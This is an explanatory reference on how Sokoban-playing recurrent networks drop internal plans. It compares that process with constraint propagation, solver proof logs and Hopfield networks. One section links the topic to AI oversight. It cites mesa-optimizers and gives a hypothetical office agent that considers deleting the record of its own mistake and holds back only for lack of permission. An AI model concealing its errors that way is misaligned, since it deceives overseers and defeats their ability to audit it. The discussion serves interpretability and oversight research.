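# How recurrent networks discard plans, and whether overseers can see what was ruled out

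## What it means for a network to consider a plan and drop it

Some neural networks that learn to act by trial and error form internal plans many moves ahead and abandon some of them before acting on them. Researchers have studied this most closely in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from the start of a level. Their network runs three rounds of computation before each move. After the first round, its internal state contained the shortest route from one of the boxes to that box's target. The route could not work because it required a push to the left that the agent (the figure the network steers) could not make. In the second round, the network replaced it with a longer route to the same target.

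The agent had not yet moved. A spectator sees only its later moves along the longer route and cannot see from the board that the network first planned a shorter one. The moves alone do not show how the network discarded the short route, or whether anyone inspecting the network later could tell that it had been there.

### Sokoban

Sokoban (Japanese for "warehouse keeper") is a puzzle game created by Hiroyuki Imabayashi in 1981. The board is a grid of walls and floor, seen from above, with boxes and an equal number of target squares. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward if the next square is free. The player wins when every box is on a target.

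The player can push boxes but never pull them. To push a box left, the player must stand on its right, and a box pushed into a corner can never be moved again. A careless push can make a level unsolvable long before this becomes apparent. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that the general game is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the puzzle. Most of the research uses small levels, with four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight squares by eight.

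### The network

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, combines the results and outputs a number called its *activation*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input. A *recurrent* network feeds some of its activations back into itself, so each step of its computation depends on earlier steps. The activations it carries forward make up its *hidden state*, which can hold a plan between one move and the next.

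*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design of the Sokoban network, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC). The version that most later work examines, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times per move. Each pass is called a *tick*. Each layer's hidden state is a stack of 32 grids, and every grid has one cell for each square of the board. Information about a square tends to be stored at that square's position in the grids, which makes the network unusually easy to inspect.

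### Why planning was in doubt

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards. The usual scheme for Sokoban subtracts 0.1 points for every step, gives one point for pushing a box onto a target, subtracts one for pushing it off, and gives ten for finishing the level. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that earned more than expected become more likely. A *model-based* learner also has an explicit model of its environment, which predicts what each action would lead to, and a search procedure that tries out actions in that model. A *model-free* learner has neither. The DRC's design includes no simulation of Sokoban or procedure for looking ahead.

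Many definitions of planning require deliberation with such a model, which would rule out the DRC. Guez and colleagues instead took what they called a behaviourist approach. They tested whether the network coped with new layouts, learned from little data and did better with more time to compute, as a planner should, and found that it did all three. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) failed on only about 1 per cent of the standard test levels, and it solved more levels when the experimenters made it wait before its first move. Guez and colleagues called such success by a model-free learner "perhaps surprising".

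A large stock of learned rules of thumb could also produce this kind of behaviour without any plan. Bush and colleagues found stronger evidence of planning using levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. The network solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without extra waiting time, but it needed three extra steps of waiting to solve at least half of those with fourteen-square corridors. The delay is consistent with a process that works along the corridor square by square, but it is only behavioural evidence. On their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Checking whether the network meets this definition requires looking at its activations.

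### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues had their network play 3,000 games. For every move, they labelled each square with the direction in which the next box would leave it (up, down, left or right), or as a square that no box would leave again. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. The probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve a Sokoban level, so good predictions suggest that the network has already worked out where the boxes will go. Probes given the raw board did far worse. Drawn as arrows across the board, the probe's predictions show the network's current plan, and Bush and colleagues found the short route in the opening example this way.

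A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* with *interventions*, in which they changed activations and checked whether behaviour changed as their explanation predicted. Their probe for which box the agent would push next scored 74 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But when they edited the activations to change that probe's output, the agent's behaviour changed to match in only 5.5 per cent of cases. The probe for the direction of each box's pushes scored 86, and the same kind of edit changed behaviour to match in about half of cases.

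To intervene on whole routes, Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one, and the network took the short one by default. They added the probe's pattern for "no box leaves here" to the hidden state along the short route, and its pattern for a push in the correct direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 per cent for random patterns of similar size. The arrows are therefore a fair guide to something that drives the agent's moves.

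The arrows are a weaker guide to why the agent drops a route. Bush and colleagues describe the agent as realising that its short route is infeasible, but the arrows show only that the route appears and then disappears. The reason comes from a human reading of the level. That reading is plausible, but confirming it would require intervening on the supposed obstacle and checking whether the route survived.

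### Constraint satisfaction problems

Computer science has an older and better understood way of ruling things out. *Constraint Programming* (Rossi, van Beek and Walsh, 2006) defines a *constraint satisfaction problem* as a set of variables, each with a *domain* of possible values, and a set of rules for which values may occur together. One of its examples is exam timetabling. Suppose that algebra can only be held on Monday, biology on Monday or Tuesday, and chemistry on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday, and that every pair of exams has students in common, so no two can be on the same day. The exams are the variables, and the lists of possible days are their domains.

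Algebra can only be on Monday, so Monday comes off the other two lists. That leaves only Tuesday for biology, so Tuesday comes off chemistry's list, and chemistry is on Wednesday. *Constraint propagation* means removing values that the rules exclude, and repeating this until no more can be removed. One standard place to stop is arc consistency, where every remaining value of a variable is compatible with at least one value of each variable that shares a rule with it. In harder problems, several values usually remain. The solver then picks one and continues. If it reaches a dead end, it undoes the choice and tries another, which is called *backtracking*.

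Every removal in the timetable has a reason we can state. For example, chemistry could not have Tuesday because biology had no other day. The removals are also safe because, as Rossi and colleagues note, a value removed this way cannot be part of any solution. The labels in the Sokoban probe look similar, with each square as a variable and "up, down, left, right, never" as its domain. Whether the similarity extends beyond the labels depends on how the network removes a value.

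### Refuted, outcompeted, deferred and unrepresented options

There are different reasons an agent may not take an option. A *refuted* option is one that the network represented and then suppressed because it ran into an obstacle or broke a rule. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces one in a 20-by-20 level. The network was extending a path backwards from a target when the path ran into a wall. Negative activation then spread back along the path, and a different branch replaced it. This happened at the fifth step of the game, so the network can prune options after its first move as well as during the pause before it.

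An *outcompeted* option is workable but loses to a stronger one. In another of Taufeeque and colleagues' levels, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were visible in the activations at the start, although the 2024 study had found no evidence of two plans at once. Within a couple of steps, the slightly stronger route had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the two directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active.

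Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network then keeps the later push in a separate set of long-term activations until the first box has gone through. This push is *deferred*, but an observer who looked only at the short-term activations could easily mistake it for a discarded plan.

An *unrepresented* option never appeared in the activations. Bush and colleagues removed a wall three steps into one level, which opened a shorter route for a box, but the decoded plan still followed the longer one. The probe found no sign of the shorter route. However, it was used to decode only one kind of fact from one of three layers, so this is only moderate evidence that the option was absent.

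These four names are working labels for this reference. The Sokoban papers do not use them, and some cases do not fit clearly under one label. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the network at first routed two boxes to the same target. One box could reach only that target, and the network soon redirected the other. A target holds only one box, so the two routes could not both be used, but the dropped route was passable by itself. Whether to call it refuted or outcompeted depends on the mechanism that suppressed it, which a sequence of arrows does not show.

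### Why the discarded options matter

The network's pruning may be a form of constraint propagation. If it is, a discarded route was impossible, and someone could in principle identify the rule that excluded it. If the network instead suppresses routes whose activations are weaker than others, it may discard good routes, and there may be no explanation beyond that difference in strength.

The other question is whether an overseer (a person or program that monitors the network) can recover what the network pruned. Taufeeque and colleagues did their work partly because they worry that capable agents may reach their goals in ways that are hard to anticipate. They connect this worry to *mesa-optimizers*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues' term for systems that learn to pursue goals through internal reasoning, possibly goals that their trainers did not intend. A record of discarded options would be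 relevant to that worry because it would show some of what a system was prepared to do.

Suppose an AI agent doing office work represents the option of deleting the record of its own mistake, but drops it because it lacks permission to delete files. Its behaviour is faultless, but its reason for dropping the option disappears if an administrator later grants that permission. An agent that never represented the deletion, or that rejected it as wrong, would have behaved the same way at first, but might well behave differently from the first agent once it had permission.

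Bush and colleagues give a harmless, small-scale example in Sokoban. They show five levels in which they removed a wall partway through, and in three of them the network's decoded plan switched to the newly opened route. Nothing indicates that the network had considered and dropped those routes before, so these don't count as cases of a discarded plan coming back. But they show that a network can adopt a previously blocked route once the obstacle is removed.

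An overseer could detect the office agent's discarded option only if it left a *trace*, meaning something in the recorded activations from which a person or program could recover it. A constraint solver can log each value it deletes and why, but nobody designed the Sokoban network to keep such a log. A plan can also be directly readable for only a very short time. The route in the opening example was readable after one tick and gone at the next, so anyone who saved the activations only at the end of each move's three ticks could not have read it directly.

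## How a constraint solver rules options out and records why

Constraint propagation began as a way of interpreting drawings. Waltz (1972), in *Generating Semantic Descriptions From Drawings of Scenes With Shadows*, described programs that took a line drawing of flat-sided blocks and worked out the three-dimensional scene it showed. Each line in such a drawing may be a convex edge, a concave edge, the outline of a block that hides something, or the border of a shadow. Only some combinations of these readings are physically possible where lines meet, but one common type of junction, the fork, still had almost 3,000.

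Waltz planned to search through the combinations by trial and error, and wrote a filtering program to shorten the lists first. The filter removed a reading from a junction whenever a neighbouring junction had no reading that agreed with it about the line between them. Each removal could leave a reading at another junction without a match, so the program repeated the check until nothing changed. Waltz was "amazed" to find that in the first few scenes, the filter alone left a single reading for every line. In harder scenes, a few lines remained unresolved, some of which Waltz also found ambiguous. The program only removed impossible readings and did not look for the most probable one, although other researchers soon tried graded versions that work with probabilities.

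### Arc consistency

*Consistency in Networks of Relations* (Mackworth, 1977) put Waltz's method and several related ones into a common form. Let D(i) be the domain of variable i, and suppose a rule links i to another variable, j. The *arc* (i, j) is consistent if, for every value x in D(i), the rule allows x together with at least one value y in D(j). Such a y is called a *support* for x. Each rule gives two arcs, (i, j) for checking the values of i against those of j, and (j, i) for the reverse. A problem is arc consistent when all its arcs are consistent.

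Mackworth wanted to prevent thrashing, in which a plain backtracking search, with no propagation, can run into the same failure many times. In one of Mackworth's examples, a value of the second variable is incompatible with every value of the third. The search repeats this failure three times, once for each value of the first variable, although the first variable has nothing to do with it. Enforcing arc consistency deletes the incompatible value once, before the search begins.

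### The AC-3 algorithm

Mackworth gave three algorithms for reaching arc consistency. The third, AC-3, is short enough to write out in full:

```
REVISE(k, m):
   for each value x in D(k):
      if no value in D(m) supports x, delete x from D(k)
   return "yes" if anything was deleted, otherwise "no"
```

AC-3:
1  delete every value that breaks a rule about its own variable alone
2  put every arc on the queue
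3  while the queue is not empty:
4     take any arc (k, m) off the queue
5     if REVISE(k, m) returns "yes":
6        put every arc (i, k) on the queue, except (m, k)
```

REVISE makes a single arc consistent. For each value of k, it searches the values of m for a support and deletes the k value if there is none.

Line 1 of AC-3 applies rules that involve only one variable, such as "chemistry cannot be on a Friday". Line 2 sets up a queue of arcs to check, and lines 3 and 4 work through it in any order. Line 6 propagates the removals. If k has lost a value, that value may have been the only support for some value of a neighbour i, so line 6 adds the arc from i to k to the queue for another check, unless it is already there.

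The exception in line 6 avoids an unnecessary check, because REVISE deleted only those values of k that had no partner in m, so no value of m can have lost a support. Mackworth's first algorithm, AC-1, rechecked every arc after any change. Waltz's procedure is essentially AC-3 with a particular order for the queue.

The running time depends on the number of rules, e, and the size of the largest domain, d. There are 2e arcs. An arc (i, k) returns to the queue only after k has lost a value, which can happen at most d times, so AC-3 calls REVISE at most 2e(d + 1) times. Each call compares at most d × d pairs of values, so the worst-case running time grows in proportion to ed³. Later algorithms store the supports they have already found to avoid repeating comparisons, which reduces the worst case to ed², the best possible.

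### A worked example

Suppose a route has to start at cell A and reach a target T. A can lead to B or D, B can lead only to C, C is a dead end, and D leads to T. B, C and D may also be "off", meaning that the route does not use them, but A must be in use. A cell can lead only to one that is not off.

The variables are the four cells, and these are their domains at the start:

- A: A→B, A→D
- B: B→C, off
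- C: off
- D: D→T, off

C has only one value because it has no exit. T is always available, so it needs no variable. The three remaining rules link A with B, A with D, and B with C, which gives six arcs. The table shows a full run of AC-3.

| Check | Arc | What REVISE finds | Arc put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A, B) | A→B has the support B→C, and A→D is compatible with anything | |
| 2 | (B, A) | both values of B are compatible with A→D | |
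| 3 | (A, D) | A→D has the support D→T | |
| 4 | (D, A) | both values of D are compatible with A→B | |
| 5 | (B, C) | B→C needs C in use, but C can only be off: **delete B→C** | (A, B) |
| 6 | (C, B) | "off" is compatible with B being off | |
| 7 | (A, B) | A→B needs B in use, but B can now only be off: **delete A→B** | (D, A) |
| 8 | (D, A) | D cannot be off, because A now has to lead to it: **delete "off"** | |

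The first four checks delete nothing. A can still choose B because B still has a way onward. The fifth check finds the dead end and removes B's only onward step, which puts the arc from A to B back on the queue. When REVISE checks that arc again, A's choice of B has lost its only support, so REVISE deletes it. The failure has now moved back from C to B to A, one rule at a time. The last deletion runs forwards, since D must be in use once A has no other next step.

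Each cell now has one value: A→D, B off, C off and D→T. The route is A–D–T, and the solver found it without guessing.

### Why propagation is safe and its order does not matter

Rossi and colleagues point out that propagation is safe, meaning that it never removes a value belonging to a solution. The proof is short. At the start, all of a solution's values are in the domains. Suppose that propagation deletes some of them, and that the first to be deleted is x, a value of variable i. REVISE deleted x because no value left in the domain of some variable j was compatible with it. But the solution also gives j a value. That value is compatible with x, since a solution obeys every rule, and it is still in j's domain, since x was the first of the solution's values to be deleted. So x had a support, and REVISE could not have deleted it.

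Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues (2026), in *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI*, proved the same property for a version of the algorithm that passes messages between rules. They showed that if the earlier messages exclude nothing that the whole set of rules allows, the next message does not either.

The final domains also do not depend on the order in which the solver takes arcs off the queue. Suppose two runs use different orders, and the first deletes a value that the second keeps. The earliest such deletion removed a value x of variable i that had no support left in variable j. The second run also makes every deletion that the first had made before that point, so by the time it ends, x has no support in j there either. The arc (i, j) is then inconsistent, so the second run cannot have finished. The same argument works with the runs swapped, so both delete exactly the same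 values. Every run finishes because there are only finitely many values to delete.

This argument works because deleting values can never give another value a new support. Mathematicians call steps with this one-way behaviour *monotonic*. *The Role of Commutativity in Constraint Propagation Algorithms* contains a general version of the result. If all the steps are monotonic, every sequence of them that reaches a point where no step changes anything reaches the same point.

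The order of the queue affects how many checks AC-3 makes. If the queue in the worked example starts with (B, C), (C, B) and (A, B), AC-3 makes the same three deletions in six checks instead of eight.

### Why solvers also need to search

Propagation is safe, but it can leave in values that no solution uses. For example, the algebra, biology and chemistry exams might each be allowed on Monday or Tuesday, with no two on the same day. Monday for algebra has a support in biology (Tuesday) and one in chemistry (also Tuesday). The same holds for every other value, so the problem is arc consistent and AC-3 deletes nothing. Three exams cannot fit into two days, but AC-3 misses this because each check involves only two exams. In route problems, a closed loop of cells that lead only to one another similarly survives because every cell in it has an onward step.

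Mackworth's paper also covers a stronger form of propagation called *path consistency*, which checks pairs of values against a third variable and would expose the exam problem. However, deleting every value that belongs to no solution is NP-hard (Bessiere, 2006, *Constraint Propagation*), so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for all large problems. Solvers therefore enforce a level of consistency that is quick to compute and do the rest by search.

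Solvers usually alternate between guessing and propagation. In the exam problem, a solver might guess Monday for algebra. Propagation then removes Monday from the domains of the other two exams, which leaves only Tuesday for both. The next check finds no support for biology on Tuesday, so biology's domain becomes empty. The solver undoes the guess, restores the deleted values, and tries algebra on Tuesday. This fails in the same way, which shows that the problem has no solution. *Last Conflict based Reasoning* describes the best-known method of this kind, which maintains arc consistency throughout the search.

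Once a solver starts guessing, it may delete options that are ruled out only under the current guess. In the A–B–C–D problem, A→B was impossible from the start. In the exam problem, the solver removed Monday from biology's options only because it had guessed Monday for algebra. That deletion was correct given the guess, but it doesn't show whether biology could be on Monday under a different guess. Someone who looked only at the current domains could not tell these two cases apart.

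### Nogoods and eliminating explanations

AC-3 does not record why it deletes a value. REVISE returns "yes" or "no", and the only lasting result is a shorter domain. Comparing the domains before and after the worked example would show which three values were deleted, but not that the first deletion caused the second. To explain its deletions, a solver has to store more than the domains.

A solver can store a *nogood*, which Bessiere defines as a partial assignment of values that does not lead to a solution. "Algebra on Monday" is a nogood in the exam problem, and "A leads to B" is one in the route problem. A nogood can also combine several values, each of which is fine without the others. Storing nogoods can keep the solver from repeating its failures, but their number can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

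Ginsberg's *Dynamic Backtracking* (1993) proposed a more compact record. An *eliminating explanation* for a variable is a pair (v, S), where v is a value the variable cannot take and S is the set of variables whose current values rule v out. When the search changes a variable's value, it drops every explanation that mentions that variable, because the reason no longer holds. The memory required is therefore at most proportional to the square of the number of variables multiplied by the size of the largest domain.

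The method can solve the route problem by search, without any propagation beforehand:

1. The search tries A→B. B now cannot be off, which gives B the explanation (off, {A}).
2. The search tries B→C. C cannot be off, which gives C the explanation (off, {B}). C has no other value, so this is a dead end.
3. B is the only variable to blame. The search undoes B→C, drops C's explanation, and gives B the explanation (B→C, {}). The empty set means that this value fails whatever the other choices are.
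4. B has no value left as long as A leads to it. The search undoes A→B, drops (off, {A}), and gives A the explanation (A→B, {}).
5. The search tries A→D. D cannot be off, which gives D the explanation (off, {A}). D→T completes the route, with B and C off.

The final record has three entries: A cannot lead to B, B cannot lead to C, and D cannot be off because of A's current value. These are the same three deletions that AC-3 made. The record also separates the two unconditional failures from the one that depends on a choice. But it no longer shows why B cannot lead to C, which was the first failure. Only C's explanation recorded that C had run out of values, and the search dropped that explanation in step 3.

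Ginsberg designed the record to speed up the search, and it did so in most of the tests. He had a program fill 19 crossword grids, with 100 attempts at each, and compared dynamic backtracking with an earlier method that erases more of its work when it steps back. Dynamic backtracking solved more attempts on six of the grids and fewer on none. On one grid it succeeded 99 times, compared with 14 for the earlier method. An outdated reason is of no use for speeding up the search, but someone auditing the search might want to keep it.

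The record also distinguishes values that failed from values that the solver did not pick. In one of Ginsberg's examples, the solver colours a map of five countries with three colours so that no neighbours match. At the end, Denmark can be yellow or blue. If the solver picks yellow, blue gets no eliminating explanation from that choice, because nothing was wrong with it. In the terms used for the Sokoban network, a value with an eliminating explanation is a refuted option. The unpicked blue is closer to an outcompeted option, except that the solver may never have tried it.

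### Proof logs

Solvers contain bugs, and users have often caught them giving wrong answers. A wrong solution is easy to detect by checking it against the rules, but a wrong claim that no solution exists is much harder to detect because there is no solution to check. Many solvers therefore write a *proof log*, a file of small deductions that a separate, simpler program can verify. The practice is best established in *satisfiability* (SAT) solving, where every variable is either true or false and every rule is a *clause*, a list of statements of which at least one must hold.

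Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, treat a proof as a sequence of steps, each of which pairs a derived fact with its reasons. The reasons must be rules of the original problem or facts from earlier steps. The worked example then has this record:

| Step | Derived fact | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B does not lead to C | C can only be off; the rule linking B and C |
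| 2 | A does not lead to B | step 1, which leaves B off; the rule linking A and B |
| 3 | D is not off | step 2, which leaves A leading to D; the rule linking A and D |

Unlike the eliminating explanations, this record keeps the whole chain of steps. To see why the route does not go through B, a reader can trace step 2 back to step 1 and then to the dead end.

Bleukx and colleagues worked with logs in DRCP, a format designed for solvers that use *lazy clause generation*. Such a solver itself needs reasons for its deductions, because it learns new nogoods from them. *Global Difference Constraint Propagation for Constraint Programming* (2026) notes that each propagation procedure in such a solver must explain every new consequence it derives. DRCP has two kinds of step. An inference step records a deduction from a single rule, along with the procedure that made it. A nogood step records something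 the solver learned from a conflict during search, along with the earlier steps it follows from.

Machines can check these logs easily, but people find them hard to read, so Bleukx and colleagues tried turning them into short explanations. They used 100 Sudoku puzzles and 100 scheduling problems that had no solution, and 102 small models with an introduced error. For the Sudoku and scheduling problems, their quickest method was about 100 times faster than building an explanation from scratch. But its Sudoku explanations averaged 86 steps, and the hardest step in each relied on an average of 7.5 rules. The slower method's explanations averaged 37 steps, with an average of 1.2 rules in the hardest step.

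Making a log more readable can also make it a less faithful account of what the solver did. Bleukx and colleagues *trim* their logs by removing every step that no later step uses. If the aim is only to prove that A cannot lead to B, trimming removes step 3 above, along with the evidence that the solver also ruled out "off" for D. In their most thorough simplification, they look for the smallest set of reasons that would justify a fact, whether or not the solver used those reasons. They show a small Sudoku in which three different sets of reasons each prove that a certain cell must be 4, although the solver can have reached the 4 through at most one of them.

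VeriPB, another widely used format, writes each rule as an inequality over variables that are 0 or 1. *PBLean* (2026) explains that the main advantage is that some arguments become far shorter. One example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are fewer holes than pigeons. Proofs of it in the basic logic of SAT solvers grow exponentially with the number of pigeons, while proofs that add and divide inequalities grow much more slowly. The exam problem is a tiny case of this principle, with three exams as the pigeons and two days as the holes.

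A VeriPB log can show that A→B is impossible by assuming it and deriving a contradiction. Let x1 stand for "A leads to B", x2 for "B leads to C" and x3 for "C is in use", with ~ for "not". The problem then consists of four numbered clauses:

1. ~x1 or x2 (if A leads to B, then B must lead to C)
2. ~x2 or x3 (if B leads to C, then C must be in use)
3. ~x3 (C is a dead end)
4. x1 (the assumption that A leads to B)

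In the syntax that *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) gives for version 3.0 of the format, the complete log is:

```
pseudo-Boolean proof version 3.0
f 4;
rup +1 ~x2 >= 1;
rup +1 ~x1 >= 1;
pol 4 6 +;
output NONE;
conclusion UNSAT : 7;
end pseudo-Boolean proof;
```

The second line gives the number of input clauses. Each derived fact receives the next free number, so the third line creates fact 5, that B does not lead to C. The fourth creates fact 6, that A does not lead to B. The fifth adds fact 6 to clause 4, the assumption that A does lead to B. The sum requires x1 and ~x1 to total at least 2, but one of them is 1 and the other is 0, so they total 1. This contradiction is fact 7, and the conclusion refers to it.

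The two lines marked "rup", short for *reverse unit propagation*, record what the solver derived but not why, so the checker has to find a justification itself. It assumes the opposite of the stated fact and applies the rules until it reaches a contradiction. For fact 5, it assumes that B leads to C. Clause 2 then puts C in use, which clause 3 forbids. VeriPB can write these justifications into a more detailed log, which a second checker, CakePB, then verifies. *PBLean* does the equivalent inside Lean, a general-purpose system for computer-checked mathematics.

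*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) also applies this kind of record to planners, programs that here look for the lowest-cost sequence of actions to reach a goal. To certify that a plan has the lowest cost, the log has to show that no lower-cost plan would work. It doesn't need to list those plans one by one, because a single deduction may exclude many at once, including many that the planner never constructed.

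## How energy-based networks settle on one consistent choice

A neural network can resolve a conflict between options by giving each option its own unit and making units for incompatible options inhibit each other. The units update until nothing changes, without any list of domains or queue of checks. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, showed why such a network comes to rest. He was interested in memory, because a network whose resting states are stored patterns can complete a pattern from a fragment. The same mathematics applies when the resting states are meant to be solutions to a problem.

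### The energy function

Each unit i has a state s_i, which is 1 (on) or 0 (off), and a *bias* b_i, a constant input of its own. The weight w_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. The total input to unit i is then

h_i = Σ_j w_ij s_j + b_i

When a unit updates, it turns on if its input is positive, turns off if its input is negative, and otherwise stays as it is. The *energy function* assigns one number to each state of the whole network:

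E = −½ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij s_i s_j − Σ_i b_i s_i

The factor of ½ is there because the double sum counts every pair of units twice.

The energy never rises if the weights are symmetric (w_ij = w_ji), no unit has a connection to itself, and the units update one at a time. To see why, suppose that only unit i changes, by an amount Δs_i. With symmetric weights, the terms of E that contain s_i add up to −s_i h_i, so the energy changes by

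ΔE = −Δs_i h_i

A unit turns on (Δs_i = +1) only if h_i is positive and turns off (Δs_i = −1) only if h_i is negative, so every change lowers the energy. The network can therefore never return to a state it has left, and since it has finitely many states, it must eventually stop. It stops in a *local minimum*, where changing any single unit would not lower the energy, although changing several might.

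Symmetric weights guarantee that a network settles. Without them, it may never settle. Suppose unit 2 switches unit 1 on, unit 1 switches unit 2 off, and without these signals unit 1 is off and unit 2 is on. The pair then goes through all four of its states in a fixed order, forever. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights and found that most runs still reached a stable state, while some alternated between two states or wandered among a small group of similar ones.

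### Two rival routes

A rule that two options may not both be chosen becomes a negative weight between their units. A weight of −2 adds 2 to the energy when both units are on, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that a box could take route A or route B, that A's unit has a bias of 1.0 and B's has a bias of 0.9, and that the weight between them is −2. The network has four states:

| Units on | Energy | Input to A | Input to B | Stable? |
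|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | +1.0 | +0.9 | no |
| A only | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.1 | yes |
| B only | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.9 | yes |
| both | +0.1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | no |

Both single-route states are stable, so the route the network settles on depends on its starting state and the order in which units update. If B is already on, A stays off, even though A alone would have a lower energy. If both units are off at the start, the first to update turns on and keeps the other off, so with a random update order the network settles on B, the weaker route, half the time.

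The result also depends on the size of the weight. At −0.95, the network always settles on route A. If B is on alone, A's input is +0.05, so A turns on, and B's input then falls to −0.05, which turns B off. At −0.5, both units end up on, which breaks the rule but has the lowest energy of the four states. A rule in an energy function is a penalty that other terms can outweigh, whereas a constraint satisfaction problem doesn't allow a rule to be broken at all.

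This example also shows why the units must update one at a time. If both are initially off and update together at a weight of −2, they both turn on, then both turn off, and repeat this forever, with the energy alternating between 0 and +0.1.

Suppose an observer sees only the final state, with A on and B off. B may have been off from the beginning, or both routes may have been on until B turned off. Someone who knows the weights can work out that A is holding B off, and that B would turn on if A were removed. But this is true in both cases, so the weights and the final state don't show whether B was ever active.

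### Encoding a problem in the weights

In *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, Hopfield and Tank (1985) used this approach on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest closed tour that visits every city once. For ten cities they used 100 units, one for each combination of a city and a position in the tour. A valid tour has exactly one active unit in each city's row and in each position's column.

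They set the weights by writing an energy function and reading off its terms:

- Units in the same row inhibit each other with a strength of 500, since a city can have only one position.
- Units in the same column do the same, since a position can have only one city.
- Every unit inhibits every other with a strength of 200, and each has a positive bias. Together these keep the total number of active units close to ten.
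- Units for different cities in neighbouring positions inhibit each other with a strength of 500 times the distance between the cities.

The first three terms encode the rules, and the last encodes the preference for short tours. Both the rules and the preference act as inhibition, which each unit adds up. If the distance term is too weak, the network finds valid but long tours, and if it is too strong, the network may not find a valid tour. Hopfield and Tank chose the strengths of the terms by trial and error.

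Hopfield and Tank's units could take any value between 0 and 1, so several options could be seen at once. Partway through one run, city A was partly active in positions 6 and 7, and cities E and F were competing for position 5. Hopfield and Tank described such states as "the simultaneous consideration of many similar tours". By the end, each row and column had one active unit, and the alternatives were no longer visible. The intermediate values also improved the result. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, the tours were little better than random.

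Hopfield and Tank started the network from 20 slightly different states. Sixteen of these runs ended in valid tours, and about half of the 20 found one of the two shortest tours out of 181,440. Any tour of ten cities can be written in 20 equally good ways, because it can start at any city and run in either direction. From a perfectly even start, the network could not settle on one of these versions and never reached a tour, so Hopfield and Tank added a little random noise to the starting state. That noise is the only reason the network settles on one version and rejects the other 19.

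### Stable states that break the rules

Four of Hopfield and Tank's 20 runs did not produce a valid tour. A much smaller network can fail in a similar way. One example is a network for the timetable from the introduction, in which algebra could only be on Monday. Without chemistry, it needs three units: algebra-Monday, biology-Monday and biology-Tuesday. Each unit has a bias of 1, and a weight of −2 connects biology-Monday to each of the other two.

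The only solution is algebra on Monday and biology on Tuesday, with an energy of −2. But suppose all three units are off at first and biology-Monday updates first. It turns on, which gives each of the other two an input of 1 − 2 = −1, so they stay off. The network is stable with an energy of −1, but algebra has no day. To reach the solution, biology-Monday would first have to turn off, which would raise the energy to 0. If the order of updates is random, the network gets stuck this way in a third of runs.

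Constraint propagation avoids this problem because it removes only values that belong to no solution. The network can suppress both values that make up the only solution, because the biology-Monday unit inhibits its rivals as soon as it is active, whether or not that assignment is possible.

The proof that constraint propagation always reaches the same result depends on the domains only shrinking. In an energy-based network, units can turn both on and off as the energy falls. The network must eventually stop, but where it stops can depend on the starting state and the order of updates. Constraint propagation can also stop early, but it then leaves several values in a domain, so the remaining uncertainty is visible. A network in a bad local minimum looks just as settled as one that has found a solution. Researchers have found false stable states in trained Sudoku networks too.

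### Relaxation labelling

Relaxation labelling lies between deleting values and adjusting activations. Rosenfeld, Hummel and Zucker developed it in *Scene Labeling by Relaxation Operations* (1976), starting from Waltz's problem of interpreting the lines in a drawing. The method gives each object a set of possible labels and repeatedly revises those labels by comparing them with other objects' labels.

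The simplest version enforces arc consistency much as Waltz's filter did, but each round checks every label of every object at once. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that this always ends in the largest set of labels in which every label has the support it needs. With n objects and m possible labels, it takes at most m × n rounds. Like AC-3, it never removes a label that belongs to a consistent solution, but it may leave an object with several possible labels.

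A drawing of a single triangle shows the limits of the filter. Each of its three lines can be labeled as a convex edge, a concave edge, or an outline with the nearer surface on one side or the other. Of the 64 combinations, eight are possible, including a floating triangle, a triangular hole and several folded flaps. Every label appears in at least one of these eight, so the filter deletes nothing, and choosing among them requires some kind of preference.

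Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore gave each label a weight between 0 and 1. In their first graded version, weights could only fall. It converged safely, but an object whose labels all had low weights pulled down the weights at every other object. In a second version, the weights of each object's labels added up to 1, like probabilities, and could rise as well as fall. But the updates were linear and usually led to the same final weights from any start. The process blurred even a correct, unambiguous starting interpretation of the triangle.

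Their third version is nonlinear and can settle on one interpretation. Let p_i(λ) be the weight of label λ at object i. The number r_ij(λ, λ′) says how well that label fits with label λ′ at object j, from −1 (they conflict) to +1 (they support each other), and d_ij says how much object j counts. The total support for λ at object i is

q_i(λ) = Σ_j d_ij Σ_λ′ r_ij(λ, λ′) p_j(λ′)

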